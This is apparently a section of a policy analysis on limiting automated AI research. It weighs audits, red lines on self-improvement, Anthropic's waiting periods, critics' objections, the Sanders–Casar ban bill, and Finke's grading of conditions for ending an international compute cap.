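Audits would slow automated research wherever agents produced work faster than people could learn what the agents had done. This limit could be tight, because relying on AI makes learning harder. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster.

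A waiting period delays well-understood research as much as research nobody has read, while an audit stops only the unread research. Staff who expected an audit would probably study for it, which Bodkin and colleagues count as a benefit. But people can understand how they trained a model without knowing whether it is safe, so research that passed every audit could still produce a model with dangerous goals.

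### The objection to red lines

Many of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw problems with any fixed red line. The most basic problem is that a precise limit tends to match the danger less closely than a phrase like "autonomous self-improvement", which is difficult to measure. One researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare". Another worried that a limit would hold back useful research if set too early and be useless if set too late. A third thought AI might reach a chosen threshold without anything bad happening, which would make the limit look silly in hindsight.

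Anthropic's experience supports the objection. The company has repeatedly rewritten its threshold to match the self-improvement it fears, and the latest version requires judgements about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. Outsiders would find these judgements harder to check than a test score.

Vague limits also have problems, as the argument over OpenAI's Critical threshold showed. One interviewee described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Rivals may prefer red lines because neither side can negotiate an exception.

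The objection is also weaker against a waiting period, which gives people time to look for danger and does not assume that a model becomes safe on the fifteenth day. A wait that is somewhat too long would slow research for a few weeks, which would do less damage than a permanent cap in the wrong place.

Researchers who doubted red lines often preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research is automated. Governments could then respond to events without setting a numerical limit in advance. METR's November assessment is an early example of what such reports could reveal. It did not oblige anyone to act, although Anthropic announced its waiting period later that month. Reports would probably be more useful if certain findings required a government to at least consider a response.

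### Too weak or unnecessary

Amodei still rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, since the argument about authoritarian states would not apply then.

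Many critics think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short and says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Even a 90-day wait plus 30 days of development would allow three generations a year, so Yoon's concern is reasonable if each generation brings a large improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can tell which models will be dangerous. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement.

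Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay says federal law should be a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

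Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy the required risk assessments with paperwork. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its own policy.

Other opponents don't want AI to slow down at all. Parekh recalls that when Amodei published his first essay in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it and Washington called it a hoax. Nvidia sells most of its chips to data centres, so a slowdown could hurt its business, but that interest doesn't refute the argument that delay harms everyone else.

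Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Regulators would not have to measure how fast AI was improving itself during the pause, but they would need to define "advanced" development. To enforce the permanent ban, they would also need a test for when AI surpasses people.

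### When a limit should end

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the regulations were in place, whatever the state of safety research by then. A waiting period also ends on schedule, even if the tests have found a serious problem, unless another rule blocks the model. Anthropic's other recent delay postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, but Amodei says the company will wait longer if he is not satisfied with its safety and security by then.

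Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an international cap on training compute should end. He looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its aim. Most set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement:

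| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

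As a condition for lifting the limit, progress in preparedness tracks the danger best, but the parties may not agree on when they are prepared enough. An absence of incidents is easier to verify, but it provides little evidence about models that the limit has kept anyone from building, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could deliberately cause an incident.

Scher and colleagues would relax the limit only once several conditions were met together. These could include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. These conditions make early relaxation unlikely, but one country could keep the limit in place indefinitely by refusing to join the project.

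Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what measures to take. AI develops much faster, so Finke would put the limits in place from the start.

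A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, the members could leave before that country finished building a data centre. Without such an outsider, he would omit the withdrawal clause, since withdrawals from arms treaties have often caused disputes.

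A fixed five-year cap on compute would become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run permitted at the end of the term would achieve as much as one 243 times larger at the start. Finke expects AI to keep improving under the cap and discusses how to raise it. The parties would also need a way to lower it during the five years, before they agree on what would make raising it safe.
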